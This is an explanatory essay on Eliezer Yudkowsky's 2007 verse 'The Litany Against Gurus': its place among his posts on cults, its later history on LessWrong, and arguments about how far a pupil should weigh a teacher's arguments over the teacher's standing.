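# Yudkowsky's "Litany Against Gurus" and the question of deferring to a teacher

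## The verse, its origin and the other rationalist litanies

"The Litany Against Gurus" is a short unrhymed poem in which a master tells a pupil to learn from him, overtake him and move on. Eliezer Yudkowsky posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 18 December 2007. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about how to think more accurately, and moved his old posts there as its first content. Those posts, mostly from 2006 to 2009, make up the Sequences, which became the shared reading of the rationalist community that gathered around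 the two sites.

In the rationalist community, a litany is a short text that people memorize and repeat to remind themselves of a habit of thought. A guru is a teacher whose claims followers accept because of who makes them. This is an extreme form of deference, which means moving one's belief or action towards another person's view because that person holds it. Most people defer to their doctor, and few consider this a failing. Deference is harder to judge when a teacher says a great deal about matters that pupils cannot easily check. Yudkowsky has become such a teacher himself, as the title of Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) suggests.

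### The poem in order

The master begins with a boast, "I am your hero!", and in the next line claims to be the pupil's master as well. He offers no grounds for either claim and never mentions what he is a master of. He then gives the pupil four commands. The first two are to learn his arts and seek his way, which he already has and a pupil can pick up by copying. The other two are to learn as he learned and seek as he sought. To follow these, the pupil must do what the master did before he had a finished art to teach, which presumably included outgrowing some teacher of his own.

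Four shouted commands follow, each more ambitious than the last: "Envy me! Aim at me! Rival me! Transcend me!" The pupil first wants what the master has, then makes it a goal, then competes with him as an equal, and finally surpasses him. It is strange for a teacher to ask for envy, which moralists usually count as a vice. One possible explanation is that envy, unlike reverence alone, makes a pupil want to reach the teacher's position.

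The pupil, now ahead, may then look back and smile, until the master gives the drill command "Eyes front!" Readers tend to remember his last words: "I was never your city, / Just a stretch of your road." He is describing himself as a part of the pupil's own journey, to be travelled and left behind. "Was never" means that he had not been the destination even when he was calling himself a hero.

The guru speaks every line of the litany, though Yudkowsky could have written it as a pupil's resolution to learn from this man and then pass him, or as an outsider's warning about charismatic teachers. The guru is the one person who stands to gain from a permanent following, so a devotee can't dismiss his warning as ignorance or spite, as he could an outsider's. But a pupil who surpasses the master because the master ordered it is still obeying him, and the poem doesn't address this. The master also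 never takes back his opening boast that he is the pupil's hero and master. He denies only that the pupil should stop with him.

No line of the poem concerns reasons, evidence or argument. "Follow the reasons, not the teacher" is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky was urging elsewhere that month, especially in "Argument Screens Off Authority", posted four days earlier, but applying it to the verse is an interpretation. A pupil could follow all the master's commands in fencing or calligraphy, where much of the teaching involves no argument. An early commenter on the verse went further, writing that its dilemma should arise only in the arts. In a true science with many contributors, the commenter wrote, nobody would follow a single hero without thinking that some part of the hero's work remained undone.

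### The essay of the same day, and what the verse was for

Yudkowsky published the verse during a run of posts about how ordinary groups turn into cults. LessWrong's dated list of his posts, which runs back from *Stop Voting For Nincompoops* (2008), dates "Affective Death Spirals", on admiration that feeds on itself, to 2 December 2007 and "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" to 12 December. "Guardians of the Truth" and "Guardians of the Gene Pool" followed on the 15th and 16th. Early on the 18th he posted "Guardians of Ayn Rand", about the devotees who gathered around a novelist who preached reason and individualism, and he posted the verse just under fourteen hours later. "Two Cult Koans", a pair of mock-Zen teaching stories, appeared on the 21st, and "Cultish Countercultishness" on the 30th.

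*Guardians of Ayn Rand* (2007) ends with an image that explains the poem. "Science has heroes, but no gods," Yudkowsky writes, and he calls the great names of the past "passed milestones on our road". The most important milestone, he adds, is the hero who has not yet arrived. He admires Newton's work, for example, but cannot take Newton as the last word on physics or mathematics, because he knows some special relativity and some Bayesian probability theory. He does not pretend that he could have made Newton's discoveries. He came later, and he concedes that progress isn't fair to the people it leaves behind. In his view, being one more milestone is the best anyone can hope for, and he thinks Rand found that position too lowly. The master in the verse is the teacher she failed to be, because he proclaims himself a hero but is content to be a length of his student's road.

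The essay matches the poem closely but not exactly. In the essay, we have already surpassed the great names, so they are no longer even our rivals, whereas the master in the poem shouts "Rival me!" because his pupil hasn't yet done so. More importantly, the essay is about humanity's progress, and Yudkowsky surpassed Newton largely because he was born three centuries later and read the right books. The poem is about one pupil who may never surpass a living teacher, so the essay's confidence about progress does not carry over to it.

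In the comments, Hanson opened the discussion by questioning whether people are biased on average towards following others, since many great failings have come from groups devoted to a leader and surely many others from groups without that devotion. Yudkowsky replied that the verse is itself about following someone, "with intent to overtake, rather than following with intent to worship", and asked when following with intent to worship is ever appropriate. So he was not arguing against having teachers. His pupil follows more strenuously than most disciples while the lesson lasts, but does so in order to overtake the teacher.

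This makes the title slightly awkward, and two other commenters questioned it. One saw a guru as someone who practises a respectable way of passing on expertise in fields where explicit reasoning is not enough. That method relies on authority, which the commenter thought made abuse more likely but did not discredit the method. The other thought that gurus produce cults only when they cannot bear to be surpassed. By that standard the speaker of the litany is also a guru, and a good one, so the poem is "against gurus" only in the pejorative sense of the word.

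Yudkowsky meant the poem as a tool for followers. He explained this most plainly when a commenter pressed him to show that he was no guru himself. He answered that someone who wanted to send that signal would not be writing verse, but that a verse to remember and repeat as a mantra "might be useful to someone ...". He added that the line about the city kept going through his own mind.

### Its later history

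When the posts moved to LessWrong, their readers sorted them into themed series and put the verse in two of them. LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of the early arrangement, lists it in "Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor", between the Rand essay and "Two Cult Koans", and in "Politics is the Mind-Killer", between "Rationality and the English Language" and "Politics and Awful Art". The verse's own page now shows only the politics series. The cult series suits it much better, because the poem has no politics in it. A reader who follows the current links sees neither the essay that explains the verse nor the posts on cults around it.

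In 2011 LessWrong's readers began to reread the whole body of Yudkowsky's posts. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011) scheduled the 702 posts in chronological order, one a day from 19 April. The user MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Litany Against Gurus*, introduced the verse with a one-sentence summary from the LessWrong wiki, which describes it as a piece of poetry on "the proper attitude to take towards a mentor, or a hero". The summary leaves out the cult and the word "guru", so the verse is presented as general advice about admiration.

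One of the two comments on the rerun raises a real objection. The commenter, who had worked as an engineer and physicist for 35 years, thought Yudkowsky's two kinds of following left out the most common kind. He worshipped nobody, but he followed some people with no plan to overtake them, because he could see that they were better than he was at thinking strategically and organising other people's work. The objection seems right as far as it goes. An instruction to transcend one's teacher suits a pupil who might do it, but offers little to the many people who will spend their careers working with someone more able and are right to keep listening.

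Around 2020, Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, created the tag *Litanies & Mantras* for texts of this kind. The verse was among the first three posts he tagged, according to the edit log on the AI Alignment Forum, which shares its tags with LessWrong. Later editors linked the tag to pages on the litanies of Tarski, Gendlin, Occam, Jai and Hodgell.

The verse is not in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 ebook of the Sequences, which LessWrong's *Rationality* describes as 333 essays in twenty-six lettered groups. The chapter list of the audiobook of Yudkowsky's *Rationality* goes straight from "Guardians of Ayn Rand" to "Two Cult Koans", and no chapter in the six volumes bears the verse's name. The omission alone doesn't tell us much, because the book gathers only "a bit under half" of what Yudkowsky wrote on the two blogs in those years, by the count in *New edition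 of "Rationality"*, the LessWrong post that announced a revised version in 2018. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018) mentions that the editors had added, removed or rearranged a fair number of essays. The contents of Yudkowsky's *Rationality* as LessWrong now hosts it still include "Two Cult Koans", but neither the verse nor the Rand essay.

### Beside the litanies of Tarski and Gendlin

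The Litany of Tarski is named after Alfred Tarski, a logician who worked on defining truth. It is a template that can be used with any statement X. LessWrong gives it as: if X, I desire to believe that X; if not X, I desire to believe that not X. The best-known example concerns a closed box that may or may not contain a diamond, and it ends "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want". Whatever the statement, the reciter pictures both answers and prefers, in advance, whichever one turns out to be correct.

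The Litany of Gendlin has fixed words and is about courage. The version in LessWrong's *The Litany of Gendlin* opens with "What is true is already so", adds that admitting a fact does not make it worse, and ends by saying that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, wrote the lines as ordinary prose in his book *Focusing*, where a user on LessWrong's *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* (2011) traced them to page 140. Read literally, the litany is open to doubt, since admitting a fact may well make life worse for someone who cannot cope with it. One reply to that worry, in the discussion under *It seems like the spirit of the Litany of Gendlin is basically false?*, treats the litany as a Stoic exercise in which people say they can endure the truth partly to become able to endure it.

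Both of these texts concern a person's relation to facts, while the litany against gurus concerns a relation to another person. Its reciter speaks as the teacher, whereas someone reciting Tarski speaks for himself, about what he wants to believe. The "I" is the man the reciter is in danger of worshipping, so repeating "I was never your city" means imagining that man letting him go. The reciter cannot adapt the verse as he can Tarski's, because it has no blank to fill, and it does not help him decide whether a particular thing the teacher said is true.

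That may partly explain why the other litanies have been used more in public. The Litany of Tarski is among the readings for Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches that grew out of the rationalist community. According to Secular Solstice's *Litany of Tarski*, people there usually recite it several times, starting with harmless claims such as "The sky is blue" and working up to "We are all going to die". In one version, X is the claim that reciting the litany helps, so anyone who finds it useless has declared a wish to stop.

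There is no evidence that people widely recite the litany against gurus, at Solstice or anywhere else. The clearest report of anyone repeating a line of it is Yudkowsky's own, from the week he wrote it. In LessWrong's list of his posts, the litany has 43 points from readers' votes, against 120 for the Rand essay and 132 for "Two Cult Koans". A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Working Mantras* named three sentences that ran through his head at work and in his jiu-jitsu class, all from a different text, the "Twelve Virtues of Rationality".

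People still write litanies. *Litanies Of The Way* (McRedmond, 2025) turns the main ideas of the Sequences into eleven litanies, which McRedmond called a fun index to them. The post drew no comments, so it shows one writer's affection for the form but is little evidence of a revival. Its opening piece, the "Litany On Litanies", is closer to Yudkowsky's 2007 verse than the litanies of Tarski and Gendlin are. McRedmond writes that an apprentice must first imitate the way that is known, and a master must discover the one to come. The reciter also promises not to mourn the litanies once they stop being useful.

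## The case for weighing a teacher's arguments over the teacher's standing

The master in the verse tells his pupil to overtake him, but the pupil must still judge whether each of the master's claims is right. Yudkowsky had written about that problem four days earlier, on 14 December 2007, in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He argues that a listener who fully understands the argument for a claim learns very little more from the standing of the person who made it.

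Yudkowsky imagines a listener named Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising assertion about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it is 90% likely. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising assertion about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Each man insists that this is the best case he could make to anyone. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

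Standing and argument stop looking like equally strong evidence once we learn more about each pair. Suppose Barry and Charles each present a full technical case, the two cases are equally good, and the references check out. Barry's advantage over Charles almost disappears, because Charles's good argument makes up for his poorer standing. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials (perhaps both are physicists, perhaps both are clowns), David keeps nearly all of his advantage, because equal standing does nothing to improve Ernie's bad argument.

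### Why a known argument leaves little for standing to add

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. It runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement becomes slippery one minute after it starts, so someone who knows the sprinkler is on should think the pavement is 90% likely to be slippery. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%, assuming nothing else makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows both facts should still say 90%, because night affects the estimate only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on, and this person already knows it is on.

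The 90% and the 9% alone don't determine that last figure, because it also depends on how the two facts are connected. Here the sprinkler screens off the night, meaning that once a person knows about the sprinkler, learning that it is night no longer changes the probability of a slippery pavement. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) illustrates the same relation with a detective. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the prints provide no further evidence of guilt.

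For Yudkowsky, an expert's opinion is like the night, and the argument is like the sprinkler. He draws a causal chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts who meet those arguments change their minds. ("In theory!" he adds.) A listener who learns only that an expert believes something can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. A listener who knows the argument itself doesn't need the first inference, so:

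P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

That is, the probability of the claim given both the argument and the expert's belief equals its probability given the argument alone.

The result depends on the direction of the arrows, and one commenter complained that Yudkowsky had assumed it. The commenter thought that rearranging some words could show equally well that authority screens off evidence, a view the commenter attributed to medieval scholastics. Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge in the comments on *Hug the Query*, a follow-up he posted the same day. He pointed out that giving a theory's supporters more authority would not make the theory true or improve the arguments for it. This seems a sufficient answer. He also allowed that noise and bias affect what experts believe, which makes their belief a weaker sign of the truth for anyone who cannot check the argument.

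In the same follow-up, Yudkowsky extends the chain to direct observation. Lord Kelvin was a far greater authority than the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics and amateur physicists. Someone who can follow the brothers' calculations has much less reason to care about this difference in authority, and someone who watches the plane fly hardly needs the calculations. Yudkowsky applies the same point to a question his own readers might be tempted to ask, whether Kelvin or the Wrights were more rational. That question is also about the speakers, and he writes that "the virtue of a rationalist cannot directly cause a plane to fly."

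### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Yudkowsky. A pupil initially gives a claim a 0.5 probability of being true. The probability that a strong argument for the claim exists is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the teacher believes the claim is 0.9 if the argument exists and 0.3 if it doesn't.

Suppose the pupil learns only that the teacher believes the claim. The chance that the teacher believes it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it is false. The pupil's credence should rise to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42) = 0.65. A pupil who instead learns that the argument exists, but nothing about the teacher, should have a credence of 0.8. Learning both also gives 0.8, because a teacher who has the argument is just as likely to believe a false claim as a true one.

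Now suppose the teacher has evidence that the pupil hasn't seen. When the argument exists, the teacher believes the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true but only 0.6 if it is false. The teacher's belief now adds information to the argument, and a pupil who knows both should assign the claim a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12), or about 0.86.

| What the pupil knows | Teacher relies on the argument alone | Teacher also has unseen evidence |
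|---|---|---|
| The teacher believes the claim | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| The argument exists | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The argument exists and the teacher believes the claim | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The argument exists and the teacher does not believe the claim | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With these figures, a well-informed teacher's agreement raises the pupil's credence only from 0.80 to 0.86, but if the teacher is unpersuaded, it falls back to 0.50. A pupil who finds an argument convincing may therefore learn more from one expert who knows it and rejects it than from several who accept it.

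A teacher and pupil may disagree about what an argument shows even when the teacher has no extra evidence. On one influential view, which Weatherson quotes from the philosopher Adam Elga, when equals disagree, each should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the question through. Weatherson objects that someone who can see an equal misapplying the evidence has learned something about how reliable that equal is. He concludes that people should not treat the fact that they have made a judgement as a substitute for the evidence behind it. This helps a pupil who has reasoned well, as Weatherson's cases stipulate, but is less help to one who cannot tell whether he has.

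### How much of the argument a pupil gets

Yudkowsky did not think the equation holds exactly in practice. It requires a listener who can follow the argument, since to anyone else a technical case is just "impressive noises". Experts are also more likely to know of counterevidence, which a listener cannot learn from the evidence in favour. And the strength of a step in an argument may rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He therefore accepted that if he and E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on Bayesian probability, made the same statement, people should believe Jaynes slightly more readily. But he thought a better argument could easily outweigh the difference, and mentioned that he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

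In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Robin Hanson argued that these conditions fail far more often than they hold. He wrote that only in a few technical fields can people present their full case to an audience able to understand it, and that even there they seldom do. They often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. A later commenter said that Yudkowsky's diagram uses one label, "argument goodness", for both the reasoning that persuaded the expert and the version the expert tells other people, although the two always differ somewhat.

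With the figures above, suppose the pupil judges arguments about as well as the teacher does, and so finds the case convincing with probability 0.9 if a strong argument exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. Being convinced should then raise the pupil's confidence in the claim only to 0.65. If the teacher also believes the claim, and the two make mistakes independently, that confidence should rise to 0.74. The teacher's opinion still counts because the pupil may have misjudged the argument.

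Yudkowsky granted that Hanson was "surely" right about how rarely people give complete arguments, but replied that people tend to trust authority too much where they can partly evaluate the arguments. He added that experts themselves follow the herd and let mathematical errors pass. He therefore recommended relying more on argument as a general heuristic, but warned against preferring a non-expert's plausible words to mathematics one can't follow. He made an exception for global warming. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that someone who tries to check the evidence personally will do even worse than someone who tries to choose an authority.

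That reply defends a heuristic, which is weaker than the equation. The equation follows from the diagram, whereas the heuristic depends on which mistake people make more often. In 2024 a commenter argued that a large part of the public now makes the opposite mistake. Popular cranks debate better than most experts and explain themselves more clearly, and experts often overlook the best objections to a crank's case. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. Worst of all, audiences tend to think they know enough to judge when they don't. Yudkowsky's conditions already exclude such listeners, but this protects them little because they don't know they are excluded.

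### When a convincing argument is no evidence

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first posted in 2013), describes discovering that he was such a listener. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, several of whom were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories could not all be true, since the story of Noah's Flood cannot record both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say about it.

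Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, he learns nothing from finding an argument convincing, and he should keep the credence he started with. In the worked example, a pupil who would be equally impressed whether or not a strong argument existed should stay at 0.5 after hearing it, and should rise to 0.65 only because the teacher believes the claim. This agrees with Yudkowsky's mathematics, but the two writers differ on how often people are in that position. Alexander thinks that 99% of people would be wrong to take ideas seriously in 99% of cases, although he still trusts his own reasoning in most fields. He also admits a drawback, which is that only people without this defence can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. His experience suggests that a pupil can test their own judgement on a subject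 by reading several incompatible theories. If each seems proven, the pupil should stop trusting their sense of proof on that subject.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, surveys a position called preemptionism, whose defenders include Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. They hold that laypeople should adopt an authority's view and let the fact that the authority holds it replace all their own reasons. Yudkowsky's ideal listener does the reverse. Preemptionism is most attractive where the layperson has no reason that the authority hasn't already considered, but it needs some way for the layperson to stop deferring. If a previously sensible doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemptionism, lets laypeople use arguments that don't require expertise: that other authorities disagree, that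 the authority has made a logical mistake, or that the claim conflicts with another field.

Jäger thinks preemptionism faces serious objections. He also distinguishes laypeople in general from novices, who are trying to become competent in the field, and notes that a novice may eventually take over from the authority. The pupil in the verse is a novice, so a rule of deference that suits a patient for life may suit the pupil only for the first year or so.

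### Deference in disguise

A pupil who has heard a teacher's reasons may still be deferring to the teacher. Emrik made this point in a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), a post about estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Emrik wrote that people who hear a forecast with technical reasons may think they were persuaded by the reasons, when their brains were using those reasons "as excuses to defer". The arguments they hear are also filtered by whether the speaker would have mentioned counterarguments and by how they came to be talking to that speaker.

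Clarke admitted to having done this "loads" and asked for a clearer statement. Emrik replied that a person who moves towards the speaker's opinion, instead of weighing the reasons and correcting for the filters, is relying on testimony. This is consistent with the chain from truth to argument to expert belief. If a pupil is convinced mainly because an admired teacher is speaking, then in that chain the pupil's conviction comes after the teacher's belief, and a pupil who treats both as evidence counts the same thing twice.

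As a remedy, Emrik suggested that people keep their independent impression, the credence they reach from the arguments alone, separate from their all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people believe. Emrik warned that this is often hard and that the two blend over time. As a rough check, a pupil can return to the example of Barry and Charles and ask whether the same case would seem as good if the delinquent had presented it.

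### Following without worship or rivalry

Under the verse, Hanson questioned whether people are biased towards following at all. If they aren't, Yudkowsky's advice to lean harder on argument corrects nothing. Neither man supported his view with data in these exchanges. Two commenters on the essay proposed that people appeal to authority when it favours their existing position and to argument when argument does. This seems at least as plausible as a general bias in one direction. If they are right, Yudkowsky's advice would be easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes an expert's conclusion could cite it.

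The engineer who commented on the verse in 2011 also asked whether following someone might simply be the better strategy. He had worked at Bell Labs and Caltech with people who were clearly more capable than he was, and he thought that Yudkowsky and Hanson were discussing following as "alphas" and leaving out the far more numerous "betas". He mentioned a man who tried for years to build a toaster alone, starting from iron ore, and failed. He wrote that he was not a chief executive or even a director, but that his share of a large, well-led group's success was bigger than anything he expected to achieve by himself.

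Yudkowsky's essay does not count against the engineer. It is about belief, and if the engineer understood an argument about a question of physics, his managers' standing would have given him no further evidence about the answer. But he mainly followed them in what he did, and understanding the argument for a plan does not give anyone the ability to carry it out. His reasons for following them also seem sound by Yudkowsky's standard, since he relied on years of watching them work rather than on their titles.

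### Going to the teacher's sources

Someone who learns mostly from one writer has trouble judging that writer's ability. Carl Shulman, in *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* (2009), explains this with a quiz experiment from 1977. Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz randomly assigned some participants to ask questions and others to answer them. Observers knew the roles were random but still rated the questioners as more knowledgeable. A teacher is always in the questioner's position, and so is a blogger, because bloggers choose their subjects.

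Shulman's main example was Yudkowsky, whose posts had introduced many readers to standard ideas from philosophy, economics and psychology. Shulman thought readers would tend to overrate the messenger, especially when a post did not mention that an idea was already published. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, had covered much of the same ground in a book published in May 2006. Shulman recommended reading such independent earlier work as a cure for hero-worship. He thought this would work for almost any admired thinker, since Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and Leibniz and Newton each developed calculus.

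Shulman also warned that a teacher's summary of opposing views can give readers just enough of the other side to stop them looking for more. He wrote that even leading philosophers of science had copied Stephen Jay Gould's misrepresentations of the psychologist Arthur Jensen without reading Jensen's work. He advised people to read the main rival views in their proponents' own words or, preferably, in a neutral textbook.

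Yudkowsky replied that he had been amazed by how far Drescher had got, but that he seldom sent readers to conventional philosophy because he thought the field was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones. Shulman answered that this was an author's point of view, and that readers need some way to confirm that an author is right to dismiss a field. He suggested picking some of the author's claims at random and comparing them with the leading rival views. This partly answers Hanson's objection, because a reader who cannot check every argument can still check a few and use the results to decide how far to trust the author on the rest.

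## Whether a teacher's own warning can prevent a following

Shulman's spot checks work only for readers who want to know whether their author is wrong. In *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, posted the same day as the verse, Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that a teacher's admirers will want to know this, even if the teacher has told them to think for themselves.

### How a movement that praised reason became closed

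Rand's novels glorify technology, business and the individual who defies the system. Yet Yudkowsky points out that the Ayn Rand Institute itself calls her philosophy, Objectivism, a "closed system". Rand's works define Objectivism, so it stopped changing when she died, and anyone who disagrees with any part of them is not an Objectivist. Yudkowsky contrasts this with Max Gluckman's definition of a science as a discipline in which this generation's fool can go further than the last generation's genius.

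In Yudkowsky's telling, Rand left the Soviet Union, wrote a book about individualism that many people liked, and gathered a circle of admirers. They kept finding nicer things to say about her, and she enjoyed it too much to stop them. She found that she had the power to crush people she disapproved of, and she used it. When she expelled a close associate after a private quarrel, many Objectivists left. They had been the voices of moderation, so only her strongest supporters remained, and nobody questioned her from then on.

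Yudkowsky calls the last stage evaporative cooling. A liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, because the ones left behind are slower on average. Suppose that 60 members of a group rate their devotion at 5 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 9. The average is 6.6. If 50 of the milder members leave, the average rises to 8.2, although nobody has become more devoted. Newcomers now meet mostly devotees, and few people remain who might contradict the leader.

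Yudkowsky thinks every cause drifts toward becoming a cult unless people actively resist, whatever it teaches. He writes that praising reason protected the Objectivists about as well as a sign saying "Cold" cools an unplugged refrigerator. He was responding to a 1993 article by Michael Shermer, who seemed to blame Rand's belief that certainty was possible. Yudkowsky answers that the atomic theory of chemistry is pretty certain too, and chemists haven't become a cult.

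Yudkowsky then argues that when a leader orders followers to justify their beliefs through reason instead of agreeing with the "Great Leader", the order "just runs a little automatic program" in which they take whatever the leader says and produce a justification that fellow followers will find reasonable. This argument also counts against his own verse.

If Yudkowsky is right, a devoted follower cannot weigh a teacher's arguments as he recommended four days earlier, because the follower starts from the belief and finds an argument to fit it. Ordering followers to use reason may even do harm, because they then think the conclusion is their own. Yudkowsky supports the claim only with Rand's circle and his general view of groups, and "just" is probably too strong, since many Objectivists did leave.

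### "Study science, not just me!"

Yudkowsky thought the most important advice Rand failed to give was "Study science, not just me!" He argued that no single person can bear the weight of a whole science, and he recommended probability theory, decision theory, the cognitive sciences and history books. This is better advice than an order to be reasonable, because it sends followers to writers who owe the leader nothing and may contradict her.

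Rand's defenders dispute Yudkowsky's account of her. In 2012, a LessWrong user replied that she did tell her followers to study science. The user also challenged the stories of Rand breaking with people over their taste in music. In the account the user cited, Rand argued with two friends about music and painting for years but stayed friends with them until they ended the friendship in 1978. In the comments on *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, one reader cited James Valliant, who had studied Rand's private journals and held that an associate had created the cultish atmosphere by screening her visitors and letters without her knowledge. Another commenter rejected this and told a story of Rand herself expelling a friend because of his wife's religion.

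These replies may be fair to Rand, but they make Yudkowsky's remedy look weaker. If she did tell her followers to study science, the movement closed anyway. And if an associate policed the circle behind her back, a teacher's good intentions may matter less than how the people closest to the teacher behave. One reader of the 2012 defence argued that, whatever humility Rand had, she failed to pass it on to her friends and students. The reader contrasted her with Confucius, who told one pupil that another, now dead, had been five times as clever as Confucius himself. A commenter on the essay recalled Marx telling French socialists that if their views were Marxism, he was no Marxist. Later movements still took his name.

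Yudkowsky was not sure that he had followed his own advice well enough. Replying to Shulman under *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* in 2009, he wrote that he occasionally noticed the problem and posted something telling people to read more textbooks. "Probably this is not enough," he added, and promised a higher standard in any canonical version of his writings. Another commenter thought his habit of citing mainly himself immediately put academics off. *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, addresses a similar accusation from Chris Hallquist, that Yudkowsky had failed to tell readers to investigate other views of quantum mechanics. Hallquist accepted that Yudkowsky's preferred interpretation was reasonable.

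### Nine superiors, six of them dead

The master in the verse shouts "Transcend me!", and a commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Carl asked whether anyone had. He asked for the names of three people who had surpassed Yudkowsky in particular areas of rationality. He also asked about general intelligence, self-sacrifice, conscientiousness, caution about disastrous philosophical errors, and creativity in philosophy and in mathematics.

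Yudkowsky named nine people. He wrote that Daniel Kahneman knew more about biases than he did, E. T. Jaynes was better at Bayesian calculation, and Robyn Dawes had taught more students of rationality. The other six roughly match Carl's list of qualities. John von Neumann was "probably brighter", Gandhi had endured more for less, and Edison had worked longer hours. Epicurus "seemed pretty skeptical", the Buddha (if he existed) was a very imaginative philosopher, and John Conway had probably created more mathematics than Yudkowsky had learned.

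Carl replied that six of the nine were dead, so they could not condemn Yudkowsky's ideas or compete with him for authority. The praise for the living was also narrow. Yudkowsky had credited Kahneman with academic knowledge of biases, but not with overcoming them. He had acknowledged how many students Dawes, an older man who taught for a living, had taught, but had not said that Dawes taught them well. Carl argued that a guru could say all this and still consider himself the most rational do-gooder alive. He asked whether Yudkowsky would name any rivals or superiors who disagreed with him on important matters and might cause him to lose supporters. He also asked where Yudkowsky had been more biased than people he argued with, such as Robin Hanson.

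Praising a living critic is a much harder test for a teacher than praising a dead genius, because it may lose him followers. Yudkowsky declined to take this test, saying he wasn't trying to signal that he was no guru. He added, "I acknowledge no superior in my own specialty," though he would expect to have many outside it. In his essay on Rand, he had complained that she "acknowledged no superior, in the past, or in the future yet to come."

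The qualification answers part of the comparison with Rand. According to Yudkowsky, one of her faults was treating her taste in music as philosophy, and he wished she could have said that she was a writer and knew nothing about music. He makes that kind of admission about most subjects. He also allows for equals, and for pupils who will later surpass him. His claim might even have been accurate, since somebody has to be the best in a small field, but he didn't name his specialty.

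But people follow a guru mainly for his specialty. Nobody became an Objectivist because of Rand's physics, so admitting that physicists knew more physics would not have weakened her influence over anyone. On the subject that drew his own readers, Yudkowsky's answer was close to the one he had criticised. Saying that he would be expected to have superiors elsewhere is a statistical estimate, which gives readers no living person to consult instead.

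Another commenter on the verse thought that posts like this would be useful the next time someone called Yudkowsky's circle a cult, and asked how many real cult leaders write about how to avoid becoming one. Carl objected that plenty of religious and political organisations accuse outsiders of bias and claim to apply the same standards to themselves, but apply them in a biased way. A warning against gurus is therefore evidence of a teacher's good faith only if gurus give such warnings less often than other teachers do. A reader of the Rand essay made the point with a joke from the film *Life of Brian*. Brian tells his disciples that they needn't follow anybody and are all individuals, and the crowd shouts this back at him in unison.

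### The charge that Yudkowsky leads a cult

LessWrong's *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement*, a user-written page, acknowledges that people have many times called the site a cult with Yudkowsky as its leader. He replied at length on 22 March 2009, the day after Shulman's post. He admitted that he couldn't tell from the inside whether long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had "developed creepy mind-control powers". It reassured him that users of Hacker News, a discussion site, made the same accusation in the same tone against its owner, the essayist Paul Graham, though Yudkowsky had never heard of Graham doing anything cultish. He concluded that the accusation had more to do with how nonconformists behave in groups.

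Yudkowsky thought the most cultish-looking behaviour on Hacker News was how hard people tried to show they were willing to disagree with Graham. He compared it to a library where a visitor picks up a book on poetry and the people nearby loudly announce that they are reading something else. When a teenager takes a book because the visitor recommended it, everyone gasps. Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel free to admire things greatly, as he admired Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

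The comparison with Graham shows that people make the accusation of cultishness too freely, which weakens it as evidence, but it cannot show that the accusation is false in Yudkowsky's case. One commenter doubted that Graham was such a clear example, because he used the site to look for founders to join his start-up programme, so users might well court him. Another thought that the few groups people call cultish probably have something in common, and proposed collecting data on many groups to find out which traits go with the label.

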